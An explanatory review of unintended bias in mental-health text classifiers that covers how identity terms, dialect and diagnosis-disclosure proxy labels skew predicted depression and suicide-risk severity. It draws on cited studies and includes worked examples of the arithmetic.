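# Unintended bias in mental-health text classifiers: how identity terms and self-disclosure affect predicted severity

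## What do mental-health text classifiers predict, and what counts as unintended bias?

A mental-health text classifier predicts from something a person has written or said whether that person is depressed, distressed or at risk of suicide, and often how severely. Developers train some classifiers specifically for this task, using texts that people have labelled. Others are large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, which receive the text with an instruction to rate it. Both kinds make mistakes, some of which are related to the writer's identity. For example, the word "gay" may raise a score, or a classifier may overlook depressed people from a group that barely appears in its training data. Unintended bias is a systematic difference in a classifier's errors or scores that is associated with an identity and not justified by the writer's condition.

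### From a text to a decision

Mental-health text classifiers differ widely in the text they analyze and the labels they predict. *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses eight datasets, including one of emails from cancer patients, several of Reddit posts, and one of short messages in the style of texts. The labels include depression or no depression, one of several categories such as anxiety or bipolar disorder, the likely cause of someone's stress, and a level of suicide risk.

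Classifiers can also take transcribed speech as input. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, used transcripts from a set of 189 clinical interviews. The transcripts were too long for one of their models to process whole, so they split each into overlapping windows of 300 words, used the model to classify every window, and assigned the person the label that most windows received.

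A classifier's prediction can depend on how much of a person's writing it processes at once. *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit* (Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues, 2021) reproduces four posts by one 27-year-old, which range from long-standing thoughts of suicide to a stated intention to die within days. A model that rated each post separately and then combined the ratings labeled the writer "ideation" (thoughts of suicide), while a model that processed all four posts as a single text gave the label "behavior", one level higher.

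A person or another program then acts on the classifier's output. A platform can show a helpline number, alert a human reviewer, refer the writer to a crisis service or move a case up a queue. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal ideation to crisis services and to measure ideation with evidence-based methods. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) cite that law and OpenAI's 2025 figure of more than 1.2 million users a week whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

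### The clinical yardsticks

The usual measure of depression is the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that patients fill in themselves. They rate how often each of nine symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. The interviews that Junias and colleagues used come with scores on the PHQ-8, which omits the question about suicidal thoughts.

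Clinicians or trained interviewers normally use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale to assess suicide risk. *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011), the paper that presented its validation, describes four measures. The first grades ideation in five steps: a wish to be dead, nonspecific active thoughts of suicide, thoughts that include a method, intent, and intent with a plan. The others cover the intensity of the thoughts (such as how frequent and controllable they are), any suicidal behavior, and how much medical damage any attempt caused or could have caused. Participants who had reached the top two steps of ideation at the start of a study had higher odds of attempting suicide during it.

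Reddit posts do not fit this scheme neatly, because many people on suicide forums are there to help others. Gaur and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they used to battle suicidal tendencies but no longer have them. A literal reading of the scale would put that user under ideation. The researchers therefore added a "supportive" category and an "indicator" category, the latter for users who mention risk factors, such as a divorce or a relative's suicide, out of sympathy with someone else. Four psychiatrists then sorted 500 Reddit users into supportive, indicator, ideation, behavior and attempt. Their pairwise agreement was good (0.79, where 1 is perfect), but when they later labeled individual posts, they disagreed so often about the indicator users that the researchers dropped all 52 of them.

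Krishnan and colleagues use four of the five labels, merging "supportive" into "indicator". A psychiatrist on their team labelled 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and matched each level to the response it calls for.

| Severity label | What the post contains | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Mentions of suicide without a sign of personal risk, such as worry about a friend | Make sure resources are available |
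| Ideation | Hopelessness, a wish not to exist, vague thoughts of death, no plan | Direct engagement, a safety plan, scheduled follow-up |
| Behavior | Thoughts about a specific method, access to means, urgency | Prompt evaluation, advice on removing means, possibly a higher level of care |
| Attempt | A recent or imminent attempt, a note, a goodbye | Emergency psychiatric care |

Severity labels on Reddit posts lose some of the information in a clinical assessment. The designers of the Columbia scale deliberately separated ideation from behavior, which earlier work had placed on one continuum, but the Reddit labels combine them again. Annotators reading old posts also can't ask follow-up questions, as an interviewer can. Krishnan and colleagues state that their labels record one expert's reading of a text and contain no information about what happened to any writer.

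The same label can also mean different things in different studies. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, uses the five Reddit labels in a prompt that defines ideation as thoughts of suicide "including preoccupations with risk factors", and lists job loss, chronic disease and mental illness among those factors. Under that definition, a writer who dwells on a diagnosis of depression could be labelled "ideation" without mentioning death. The psychiatrist's rubric in the table supports that reading much less. Researchers therefore need to check how the rubric defines the labels before they call a jump in predicted severity after the words "I was diagnosed with depression" a bias.

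### Thresholds and errors

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for acting on it. The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, works the same way. In its original validation, mental-health professionals interviewed 580 primary-care patients without knowing their scores and found major depression in 41 of them.

With the threshold at 10, the questionnaire flags 103 patients. Of these, 36 have major depression (true positives) and 67 do not (false positives). Another 5 patients have major depression but score below 10 (false negatives). The true positive rate, the share of patients with major depression who are flagged, is 36 of 41, or 88%. The false positive rate, the share of patients without major depression who are flagged, is 67 of 539, or 12%. Precision, the share of flagged patients who have major depression, is only 35% because major depression is uncommon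 in the sample. Of the 67 false positives, 34 have another depressive disorder, so whether those 34 count as errors depends on what the test is for.

F1 combines precision (P) and the true positive rate (R) in one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is 1 for a perfect classifier. At a threshold of 10, F1 is 0.50. Raising the threshold to 15 increases F1 to 0.58 because false positives fall from 67 to 27, even though the questionnaire misses 13 depressed patients instead of 5.

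A classifier's score for separating high from low severity can hide errors between individual levels. Krishnan and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation tool, which platforms use to flag harmful content, on their 516 posts. It reached an F1 of 0.86 at separating the two higher levels from the two lower ones. Its average F1 across the four individual levels was only 0.395, largely because it overestimated severity. It labelled 69 of the 123 "behavior" posts and 21 of the 54 "ideation" posts as "attempt". The best language model, using a prompt with clinical definitions, averaged 0.562. The psychiatrist who labelled the posts also wrote that prompt, which probably accounts for part of the model's lead.

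Classifiers are generally poor at distinguishing fine gradations of suicide risk. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.92 when classifying depression as present or absent in the patient emails, but only 0.35 on the five Reddit suicide-risk labels. The question of bias is whether such errors affect some groups of people more than others.

### Where the term comes from

The phrase "unintended bias" entered text classification through work on toxic comments, meaning comments rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier built at Jigsaw, a Google unit, to spot such comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The team had 127,820 comments that human raters had marked as toxic or not. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores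 to sentences like "I am a gay man".

The cause was in the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. In a held-out sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same rate, about 58% of its comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58). The word therefore helped predict the label in that dataset, but the association was spurious because the word doesn't make a comment rude. Other identity terms showed the pattern weakly or not at all. "Black" appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, and "atheist" was slightly less common in toxic comments than overall.

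Dixon and colleagues point out that every classifier has an intended bias, in their case toward scoring toxic comments above harmless ones. They define unintended bias narrowly, as a model performing better on comments that contain some identity terms than on comments that contain others. They based the definition on the words in a comment partly because developers often have no demographic information about who wrote it. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) later described the problem in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* as identity-related content skewing a classifier's scores, and added that measuring it requires a test set with reliable labels. That requirement is hard to meet in mental health, where many datasets rely on proxy labels such as forum membership.

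The 2017 paper also distinguishes bias in a model from unfairness in its use. If a website deletes high-scoring comments, the inflated scores silence people who write the word "gay". If moderators instead review high-scoring comments first, these people may see their comments published sooner, while everyone else waits longer. Similarly, a mental-health classifier that overrates distress in posts by gay writers could lead to unwanted interventions on one platform and quicker replies from counsellors on another, while other users wait longer for help.

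### Three problems under one name

Later work applied the word "bias" well beyond identity terms. In toxicity research, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) sorts biases by where they enter (the choice of texts, the wording, the human labels) and by whom they affect. For mental-health classifiers, three problems need separate names because they need separate tests.

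**Bias triggered by an identity term.** A classifier has this bias if adding "I'm gay." to the start of a post about exhaustion at work, with nothing else changed, raises the predicted severity. This is the problem Dixon and colleagues described, in a new setting. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of counterfactual test on six language models, using posts about suicidal thoughts and other distress. The models' recognition of suicide risk differed little between marginalized and majority identities, but several models showed a bias that a severity score alone would have missed. They more often attributed the writer's distress to presumed identity-related hardship when the identity was a marginalized one, even though the writer had drawn no such connection.

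**Unequal accuracy across author groups.** A classifier can be less accurate for some groups of authors even when the text doesn't mention identity. Junias and colleagues trained a model to detect depression from the interview transcripts and compared its true positive rates by race and ethnicity. The rate was 71 percentage points lower for Hispanic participants than for White participants, and 25 points lower for African American participants. These estimates are imprecise because the data contained only three depressed Hispanic participants and nine depressed African American participants, so a single person can change the Hispanic rate by about 33 percentage points. They still illustrate how a model can miss depressed people in one group more often than in another.

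**Bias triggered by dialect or style.** In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested emotion classifiers on tweets in General American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammatical rules, such as the habitual "be" ("I be out every Friday"). Only African American annotators fluent in AAVE labeled the emotions in the AAVE tweets. Among tweets in which annotators found no anger, SpanEmo, a widely used classifier, predicted anger in 25% of those in General American English and 60% of those in AAVE. Developers use emotion classifiers in well-being monitoring and therapy chatbots, so the error would carry over to these tools, even though anger is not a severity label. Style can also cause errors in depression classifiers directly. Frequent use of "I" and "me" is a well-known marker of depression, but Junias and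 colleagues cite evidence that how well it predicts depression depends on race, so a classifier that relies on it may miss depression in people for whom it is a poor marker.

These problems can cause one another. A classifier that misreads a dialect will probably be less accurate for the group that uses it most, but dialect and group are not the same. Many African Americans do not write in African American Vernacular English, and other people use some of its features. Experimental results also depend on which cue signals an identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) analyzed 14.8 million prompts from simulated or real requests for advice and found that different signals of the same identity changed language models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. Wang and colleagues changed only the group that each model was told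 a text came from, not the text itself. Their method can show how naming a group affects a model's output, but not whether the model correctly interprets how members of that group write about depression.

Classification errors do harm whether they lead to overreaction or underreaction. Krishnan and colleagues write that overreacting can lead to an unwarranted involuntary evaluation, a call to an emergency contact, or the loss of a place where the person felt safe to talk. Any of these can discourage someone from seeking help again. If the post also says that the writer is gay or trans, an alert to a parent or school can reveal that too. Underreacting means missing what may be a short period when a rapid evaluation, or removing the means of suicide, could save a life.

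Reducing one error can increase the other. Gaur and colleagues compared a model that processed all of a user's posts as a single text with one that processed them in sequence. The sequential model was less likely to misclassify supportive users as suicidal, but it classified 42% of users with suicidal behavior as supportive, compared with 20% for the single-text model.

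## How does labelling people by what they disclose distort what a classifier learns?

Few research groups can match people's writing to clinical assessments, because assessments are expensive and medical records are private. Most groups therefore infer proxy labels from what people do online, usually from a diagnosis disclosure, such as "I was diagnosed with depression", or membership of a mental-health forum. Either one yields hundreds or thousands of labelled users for little money. But both select people who engage with mental illness in public, so a classifier trained on them learns to detect that openness as well as illness.

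### Searching for "I was diagnosed with"

Coppersmith, Dredze and Harman (2014), in *Quantifying Mental Health Signals in Twitter*, set out the recipe that much later work follows. They used public tweets from 2008 to 2013 and worked in four steps:

1. Search a large collection of health-related tweets for phrases like "I was diagnosed with X", where X is depression, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or seasonal affective disorder.
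2. Read the matches and throw out jokes and quotations.
3. Download up to 3,200 recent tweets from each remaining user, and drop anyone with fewer than 25 tweets or with less than 75% of them in English.
4. Put 10,000 random Twitter users through the same filters to get controls, which left 5,728.

About 5,000 users matched the depression phrases. The researchers read half of those statements and, after applying their filters, kept 441 users, fewer than one in five of those whose statements they read. The group was still large for the time, since an earlier study that recruited people through surveys had 117 depressed users. The classifier identified 48% of the depression group at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the controls.

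A year later, *From ADHD to SAD* (Coppersmith, Dredze and colleagues, 2015) extended the method to ten conditions and replaced the random controls with matched ones. People with PTSD, for example, tend to be older than the average Twitter user, so a classifier could separate them from random controls partly by age. The researchers estimated every user's age and gender from their word choice and paired each diagnosed user with the most similar control. They did not match on anything else, so the two groups could still differ in race, religion, sexuality or interests.

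According to Harrigian and Dredze's *Then and Now* (2022), the depression data from this work became one of the most widely used datasets in the field. Researchers still search for such phrases. *X-pressing Intimacy* (2026), a study of how people disclosed mental illness on Twitter before and after Elon Musk bought it, used five phrases each for depression, bipolar disorder and anxiety. The study warns that a matching phrase alone does not verify a diagnosis and may not be a literal disclosure.

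### Using a forum as a label

Some researchers label people by what they follow or where they post instead of by what they disclose. *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work that counted the followers of a Twitter account about living with schizophrenia as people with schizophrenia. The followers of such an account probably also include relatives, clinicians and charities.

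Researchers have even assigned severity labels by forum. Yang, Zhang and Muresan (2021), in *Weakly-Supervised Methods for Suicide Risk Assessment*, started with users of r/SuicideWatch whom annotators had placed at no, low, medium or high risk. The training data contained too few low- and medium-risk users, so the researchers sampled users from two other Reddit forums, looked through the sample by hand, and labelled all the r/Anxiety users low risk and all the r/depression users medium risk. They reasoned that anxiety and depression are risk factors for suicide.

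That reasoning supports a claim about averages. People who post on r/depression may well be at higher risk than people who post about football, but it doesn't follow that each of them is at medium risk. A user who asks the forum about the side effects of an antidepressant is labelled medium risk even if they say they want to live.

The extra users did improve the classifier. Adding r/depression users equal to 8% of the training data raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four levels, from 0.427 to 0.498. The details are less encouraging for the label itself:

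- F1 for medium risk, the level that the new users were supposed to illustrate, went from 0.333 to 0.327. Most of the gain was at low risk, where F1 rose from 0.077 to 0.273.
- Adding the same number of users from unrelated forums, such as sports, and labelling them all low risk raised macro-F1 to 0.460. Nearly half of the improvement may therefore have had nothing to do with depression.
- On the validation data, macro-F1 peaked at 0.471 when r/depression users made up 8%, and fell to 0.408 at 32%.

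The scores for single levels are rough because the test set has only 125 people, but the results are what one would expect from labels that carry some information and a lot of noise. Yang and colleagues limited the amount of labelled data because they had no experts to check the labels.

### Who counts as ill, and who counts as healthy

Under the disclosure recipe, a user gets a positive label only if they are ill and also say so in public. Leaving false disclosures aside, the probability of a positive label for a user who writes text *x* is

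P(label | *x*) = P(ill | *x*) × P(discloses | ill, *x*).

A word can predict a depression label either because people who use it are more likely to be depressed or because depressed people who use it are more likely to disclose their depression. In an invented example, 10% of gay users and 10% of straight users are depressed, but 20% of the depressed gay users disclose it publicly and only 10% of the depressed straight users do. Then 2% of the gay users and 1% of the straight users get the label, so being gay doubles the chance of a depression label although it has no connection with depression in these data. The classifier cannot separate the rate of depression from the rate of disclosure because its training labels reflect only the product of the two.

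When people in a group keep quiet about mental illness, its depressed members go into the control pool as examples of health. Coppersmith and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that their controls probably included hundreds of people with the conditions they were studying. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) cites an estimate that 8.1% of American adults have major depression at any given time. At that rate, roughly 464 of the 5,728 controls in the 2014 study would have been depressed, more than the 441 people in its depression group.

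This error rate is modest, since 92% of the controls would still have the right label. The mislabelling even makes the classifier look worse than it is, because correctly flagging one of the 464 depressed controls counts as a false positive. The harm is that the mislabelled people are those who don't talk about a diagnosis, perhaps because they never saw a doctor or because their family would disapprove, and the classifier learns to treat their way of writing as healthy. Aguirre and colleagues also found that White users were overrepresented in two datasets built this way.

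### Old diagnoses

A diagnosis disclosure doesn't show how severe a condition is, and often doesn't show whether it is current. Someone who writes "I was diagnosed with depression" may have seen the doctor last week or ten years ago. *RSDD-Time* (2018) addresses this gap in timing by annotating 598 such statements from Reddit for whether the condition was current and how recent the diagnosis was.

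Among people labelled as depressed because they disclosed it, the share who are currently ill can be small. *Deep Temporal Modelling of Clinical Depression through Social Media Text* (2022) reports a check of users from an existing Twitter dataset, all of whom had posted a disclosure. After the researchers excluded sarcasm, song lyrics and people who doubted their own diagnosis, only about 20% of the users qualified as having ongoing depression. A classifier trained with the other 80% labelled "depressed" learns from jokes, recovered people and people whose condition nobody can determine. Reading the matched posts carefully, as in the original method, removes the jokes but not the recovered people.

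Harrigian and Dredze examined how well a classifier performs as its labels age. They took the 2015 depression dataset, collected newer tweets from the same accounts, and divided all the tweets into three periods. For each period they trained a simple classifier on word frequencies, repeating this with 1,000 random splits of the users. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random member of the depression group above a random control (0.5 is chance). AUC was 0.71 for 2012–2015, 0.66 for 2015–2018 and 0.68 for 2018–2021.

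The drop was surprisingly small. If many people had recovered in six years, their tweets should have become much harder to distinguish from those of the controls. Most of them may have stayed depressed, or the classifier may have relied on something more stable than depression, such as personality or hobbies. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and it is also weakened because the researchers could recover only 172 of the original 872 controls.

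### Topics and giveaways

Some evidence supports the second explanation. When Harrigian and Dredze looked at which phrases influenced their classifier, they found an unexpected number of fan accounts for singers such as Harry Styles and Demi Lovato in the depression group, and an unusual number of daily horoscopes in the control group. People were discussing young celebrities' mental health at the time, which partly explains the fan accounts, but the horoscopes have no clear clinical meaning. The researchers filtered out such tweets before measuring the AUCs above, but they could only remove the patterns they had noticed.

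Identity terms can become associated with a label in the same way. People in support forums write about their lives, including conflicts with parents over sexuality or the strain of moving to a new country. If the controls come from forums about games and sports, the words "gay" and "immigrant" will be more common in the positive class because the forums discuss different topics, even if gay people and immigrants are no more likely to be ill than anyone else. Harrigian and Dredze did not test identity terms, so this is an inference from how the data are produced.

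A related problem affects forums about other risks. Yang and colleagues applied their best model to 2,863 posts from r/opiates, where people discuss doses and withdrawal. The writers had also posted on r/SuicideWatch, so many may have been in danger. The model assigned at least some suicide risk to 69% of the posts. The researchers took this as a sign of success because it roughly agreed with another team's crowdsourced labels. But they had no labels for these posts, so they could not check how often the model had responded to the topic of drugs instead of the writer's state.

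The most obvious clue to a user's label is the disclosure itself. In 2015, Coppersmith and colleagues deleted the tweets they had used to verify each diagnosis, but noted that other disclosures might remain. If someone mentioned their diagnosis in ten tweets and only one was deleted, the other nine would stay in the data. A classifier can then score well by detecting the word "diagnosed", and testing it on more users from the same dataset won't expose the problem, because their tweets contain the same clue. Outside the dataset, that classifier would tend to wrongly flag people who mention an old diagnosis but feel fine.

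### A test on real patients

Ernala and colleagues checked proxy labels against clinical ones, using three Twitter datasets they built for schizophrenia. The first counted everyone who followed a schizophrenia support organization as ill. The second relied on people's own disclosures of a diagnosis. For the third, two psychiatrists read each disclosure with the ten posts before and the ten after it, and kept only the disclosures they judged genuine. The researchers trained one classifier on each dataset and a fourth on the posts of clinically assessed volunteers. They tested all four on 20 patients and 9 healthy people whose posts were not used in training.

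| Source of the labels | AUC on its own kind of data | AUC on the clinical test group | Patients identified (of 20) | Healthy people wrongly flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the organization | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Diagnosis disclosure | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Disclosure checked by psychiatrists | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical assessment | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The classifier that scored best on its own data did worst on the patients. Its AUC of 0.20 was well below chance, meaning that it usually ranked healthy people above patients. It gave the terms "mental health", "illness" and "stigma" strong weight toward schizophrenia, while swearing and the word "I'm" counted against it. It did badly because it had learned to recognize mental-health advocacy, which few of the patients engaged in. It missed one patient who swore a lot and flagged a healthy participant who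 had joked about using a phone in day mode because of being mentally ill.

The classifier trained on disclosures that psychiatrists had checked identified 15 patients, but it also flagged 8 of the 9 healthy people. It labelled nearly everyone ill, and its AUC was no better than chance, so the checking helped less than the 15 identifications suggest. The psychiatrists could confirm that a disclosure looked sincere, but this didn't make the people who disclosed representative of other patients. Most of the patients had private accounts, and one whom the classifier missed wrote mainly about travel and hobbies.

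The labels' share of the failure is harder to determine. There were only 9 healthy people, so each one misclassified raises the false positive rate by 11 percentage points. The proxy datasets also came from Twitter, while 99% of the posts in the clinical data came from Facebook, which gave the fourth classifier an advantage. The researchers defended the mixture by showing that the patients' language on the two sites was very similar (0.98 on a scale where 1 is identical). This is weak reassurance, because the disclosure dataset was also 0.98 similar to the patient data by a comparable measure, and the classifier trained on it still failed. The study is strong evidence that a classifier can score well on proxy labels and still be useless on patients, but it is weaker evidence about the size of the gap and covers only schizophrenia.

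Changing platform also makes depression classifiers perform worse. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze trained classifiers on proxy labels from one site and found that they performed substantially worse on others. They also warn that confounding factors in such datasets can lead researchers to overestimate how well their classifiers work.

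Most of the field has been exposed to these problems. *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (Cao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 studies, mostly about depression. About 80% used non-random samples, nearly two-thirds relied on Twitter, and more than 90% analyzed English. Only 23% explicitly dealt with subtleties such as negation, which distinguishes "I was diagnosed" from "I was never diagnosed". About 17% failed to separate their training and test data properly, which inflates scores for reasons unrelated to the labels. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, a review of 75 earlier studies, found no standard process for judging whether such work is valid.

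### Do automatic labels reward different words?

If proxy labels encourage classifiers to rely on vocabulary, words should predict automatic labels better than they predict human ones. Hassan (2026), in *The Divergence Hypothesis*, tested this on four datasets totalling 12,906 short texts. In two of them, human annotators had judged whether the writer sounded stressed or distressed. The other two have automatic labels. In one, every post by a user who had disclosed a diagnosis counts as stressed, and in the other the label depends on the forum or on keywords.

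Hassan compared classifiers that used only features of style, 154 in all, with classifiers that also used fragments of three to five characters as word features. The style features included sentence rhythm, negation and punctuation. Both kinds of classifier were scored by macro-F1.

| Dataset | Labels | Style only | Style and words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Human | 0.739 | 0.679 |
| Twitter | Human | 0.701 | 0.617 |
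| Twitter | Automatic, from diagnosis disclosures | 0.504 | 0.567 |
| Reddit | Automatic, from forum or keywords | 0.681 | 0.658 |

Adding words lowered macro-F1 by an average of 0.072 on the human labels and raised it by an average of 0.020 on the automatic ones. Among the automatic labels, words helped with those from diagnosis disclosures but hurt slightly with those from forums and keywords, so the evidence for a vocabulary shortcut comes only from the disclosure dataset. That evidence is somewhat stronger because the human-labelled tweets come from the same source as that dataset, which makes a difference between platforms an unlikely cause.

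The statistical evidence is also mixed. Hassan's main estimate is that the advantage of structure and style over words was 0.037 larger under human labels, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.010 to 0.065. That interval comes from resampling texts within the four datasets, so it can't show whether the result would hold in a fifth. A permutation check, which tests whether the pattern could arise by chance, gave p = 0.092, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

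There are also problems with what the comparison measures. Hassan reports that stress keywords were removed from the human-labelled Twitter texts as a precaution against trivial clues, but this would make words less useful there regardless of who did the labelling. And 110 of the 154 "style" features are based on counts of words in categories such as emotion and social life, so the style classifier also used vocabulary.

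Hassan acknowledges that the disclosure labels conflate having a disorder with being stressed, because a person with a diagnosis does not express distress in every post. In a side result that illustrates this, a small version of Meta's Llama 3, given three examples, identified 98% of the stressed posts in the human-labelled Reddit data but only 20% of the posts labelled stressed in the disclosure dataset. Hassan attributes the gap to the model's reliance on stress vocabulary, but it is at least as likely that most of the disclosure posts were not about stress and that the model classified them correctly.

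Hassan's study suggests that a classifier trained on labels from diagnosis disclosures learns to rely on vocabulary. Hassan did not test identity terms, so the study does not show whether that vocabulary includes "gay", "Muslim" or "immigrant".

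## How does an identity word change a predicted score?

A classifier learns which words, or patterns of words, best predict the labels in its training data. If "trans" or "Muslim" is more common in posts with one label than in posts with the other, the classifier will use that difference, whatever its cause. Adding one such word to a post can then change its predicted score.

### The arithmetic in a simple classifier

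Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 posts, half labeled "severe" and half labeled "mild". The word "trans" appears in 200 of them, 160 severe and 40 mild, perhaps because many of the severe posts come from a support forum where people also discuss gender. Of the other 9,800 posts, 4,840 are severe and 4,960 are mild.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a post. The total is the log-odds of "severe", ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability, so log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 0.5. If "trans" is the only word in the model, its best-fitting weight is the log-odds of "severe" among posts with the word minus the log-odds among posts without it:

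ln(160/40) − ln(4,840/4,960) ≈ 1.39 − (−0.02) = 1.41

A real classifier uses thousands of words, and including them can change this weight, but suppose it stays at 1.41. A mild post about a bad week at work has log-odds of −1.0, or a probability of 0.27. If the writer also mentions being trans, the log-odds rise to 0.41 and the probability to 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier now flags the post, even though the week it describes is no worse.

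At that threshold, the word flips only posts that would otherwise score between 0.20 and 0.50. A cheerful holiday post at 0.05 rises only to 0.18. But if a platform lowers its threshold to 0.2 to catch more people at risk, the word flips posts that would otherwise score between 0.06 and 0.20, and that range probably contains many more ordinary posts.

The same arithmetic lowers scores for a term that is common among the controls. Suppose "Muslim" also appears in 200 posts, but 40 are severe and 160 are mild because depressed Muslims in the dataset rarely disclose their illness. The weight is then ln(40/160) − ln(4,960/4,840), or about −1.41. A severe post at log-odds of 1.0 (probability 0.73) falls to −0.41 (probability 0.40), so the classifier misses it.

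Training produces both weights because they improve accuracy on this dataset. A classifier that labels every post containing "trans" as severe gets 160 of them right and 40 wrong. Those 40 errors are only 0.4% of the data, so a developer who looks only at overall accuracy would see nothing wrong.

### Neural models have no single weight for a word

Most recent classifiers are neural networks that begin by turning each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents how the word is used. In *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds. Static embeddings, such as Word2Vec and GloVe, give a word the same numbers wherever it appears. Contextual models, such as BERT, also use the surrounding text to compute the numbers. In a contextual model, "trans" might raise the score of "I'm trans and I can't sleep" and have no effect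 in a post about trans fats. A developer therefore has to measure the word's effect by changing it in actual posts and running the model again, because it can't be looked up in a list of weights.

The way a text signals an identity can matter more than which identity it signals. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* measured how far each cue shifted language models' answers to requests for advice, compared with no cue. When the same kind of cue signaled Black and White users, the two sets of shifts correlated almost perfectly (about 0.98). When different kinds of cue, such as a name and a dialect, signaled the same group, the correlation was only about 0.66. So if a score changes after someone adds "I'm trans", part of the change may come from stating any identity, and "I'm cisgender" might have moved the score too.

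### Deleting the word leaves its substitutes

Deleting "trans" from the training data may not remove the bias if another word appears in many of the same posts. Suppose that 150 of the 200 "trans" posts in the invented dataset also contain "transition", 120 of them severe and 30 mild, and that no other posts contain it. After the deletion, "transition" gets a weight of ln(120/30) − ln(4,880/4,970), or about 1.40. Three quarters of the affected posts therefore score almost exactly as before.

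Minot and colleagues observed this kind of recovery in about 1,300 medical records. They trained BERT to predict a patient's gender from the text and scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The model scored 0.94 on the original records. With 20 hand-picked gendered words removed, it scored −0.06 after one pass through the training data and 0.88 after ten. A version of BERT trained on clinical notes recovered less, to 0.56.

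Clinical notes can also indicate a patient's race without stating it. For *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) deleted words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian" from nurses' notes on Black and White patients at hospitals in Boston and New York. Their best model still distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Some of the clues were medical, such as "sickle", for sickle cell disease. Others reflected how nurses describe patients. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" were associated with White patients, as was "husband", even among married women. When the researchers also removed the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes, the AUC was still 0.73.

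People reading the same notes don't notice these clues. Adam and colleagues showed ten of the redacted notes to 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and said they were guessing in about three quarters of cases. A clinician who checks a classifier's input for signs of identity would probably miss most of them.

A model can also use traces of race in redacted notes to reproduce a biased label. Adam and colleagues randomly assigned an imaginary condition to half of 4,028 real patients, then assigned treatment for it in a way that favored White patients. They trained a simple classifier to recommend treatment from the redacted notes. When the racial gap in treatment was 30 percentage points in the training data, it was nearly 10 points in the model's recommendations. Redaction reduced the bias but did not remove it, because the model could still infer race,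 though imperfectly.

In *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on patient phenotyping*, however, Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah (2023) replaced gendered words in clinical notes with neutral ones ("she" became "patient") and found that classifiers trained on the altered notes could not predict gender. They concluded that too little gender information remained, but the test is weak evidence for this. They had only 360 training notes, which gives a model little chance to learn subtler signs of gender, and they tested on notes that still had their pronouns. The classifiers' recall also averaged only 32% to 37% for the two genders. A classifier with no information would average about 50%, so these had probably learned a pattern that produced wrong predictions on the test notes. Sogancioglu and colleagues expect gender to be harder to remove from social media posts, because the writer's gender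 affects the whole text.

### Associations from outside the training data

In the invented example, every association came from the 10,000 labelled posts. A neural classifier also picks up associations from pretraining, an earlier stage in which it learns from enormous collections of general text. Embeddings give similar numbers to words that occur in similar contexts. If a classifier learns that "panic" and "anxious" indicate severity, any word with similar numbers will tend to raise the score too, including an identity term that never appeared in a labelled post.

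Straw and Callison-Burch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models*, looked for associations between identity words and mental-health terms in Word2Vec, trained on about 100 billion words of news, and in GloVe, trained on Wikipedia, news and web pages. Both models represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and one method used arithmetic on these vectors to solve analogies. Subtracting the vector for "British" from that for "depression" and adding the one for "Irish" gave a vector whose closest mental-health term was "alcoholism". The analogy "White is to depression as Black is to" gave "undergone electroshock therapy".

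They also searched Word2Vec for the psychiatric term closest to each identity label. Similarity runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the same position.

| Identity label | Closest psychiatric term | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | Anxiety disorders | 0.28 |
| Native American | Substance abuse | 0.27 |
| Cisgender | Substance abuse | 0.22 |
| Queer | Substance abuse | 0.20 |
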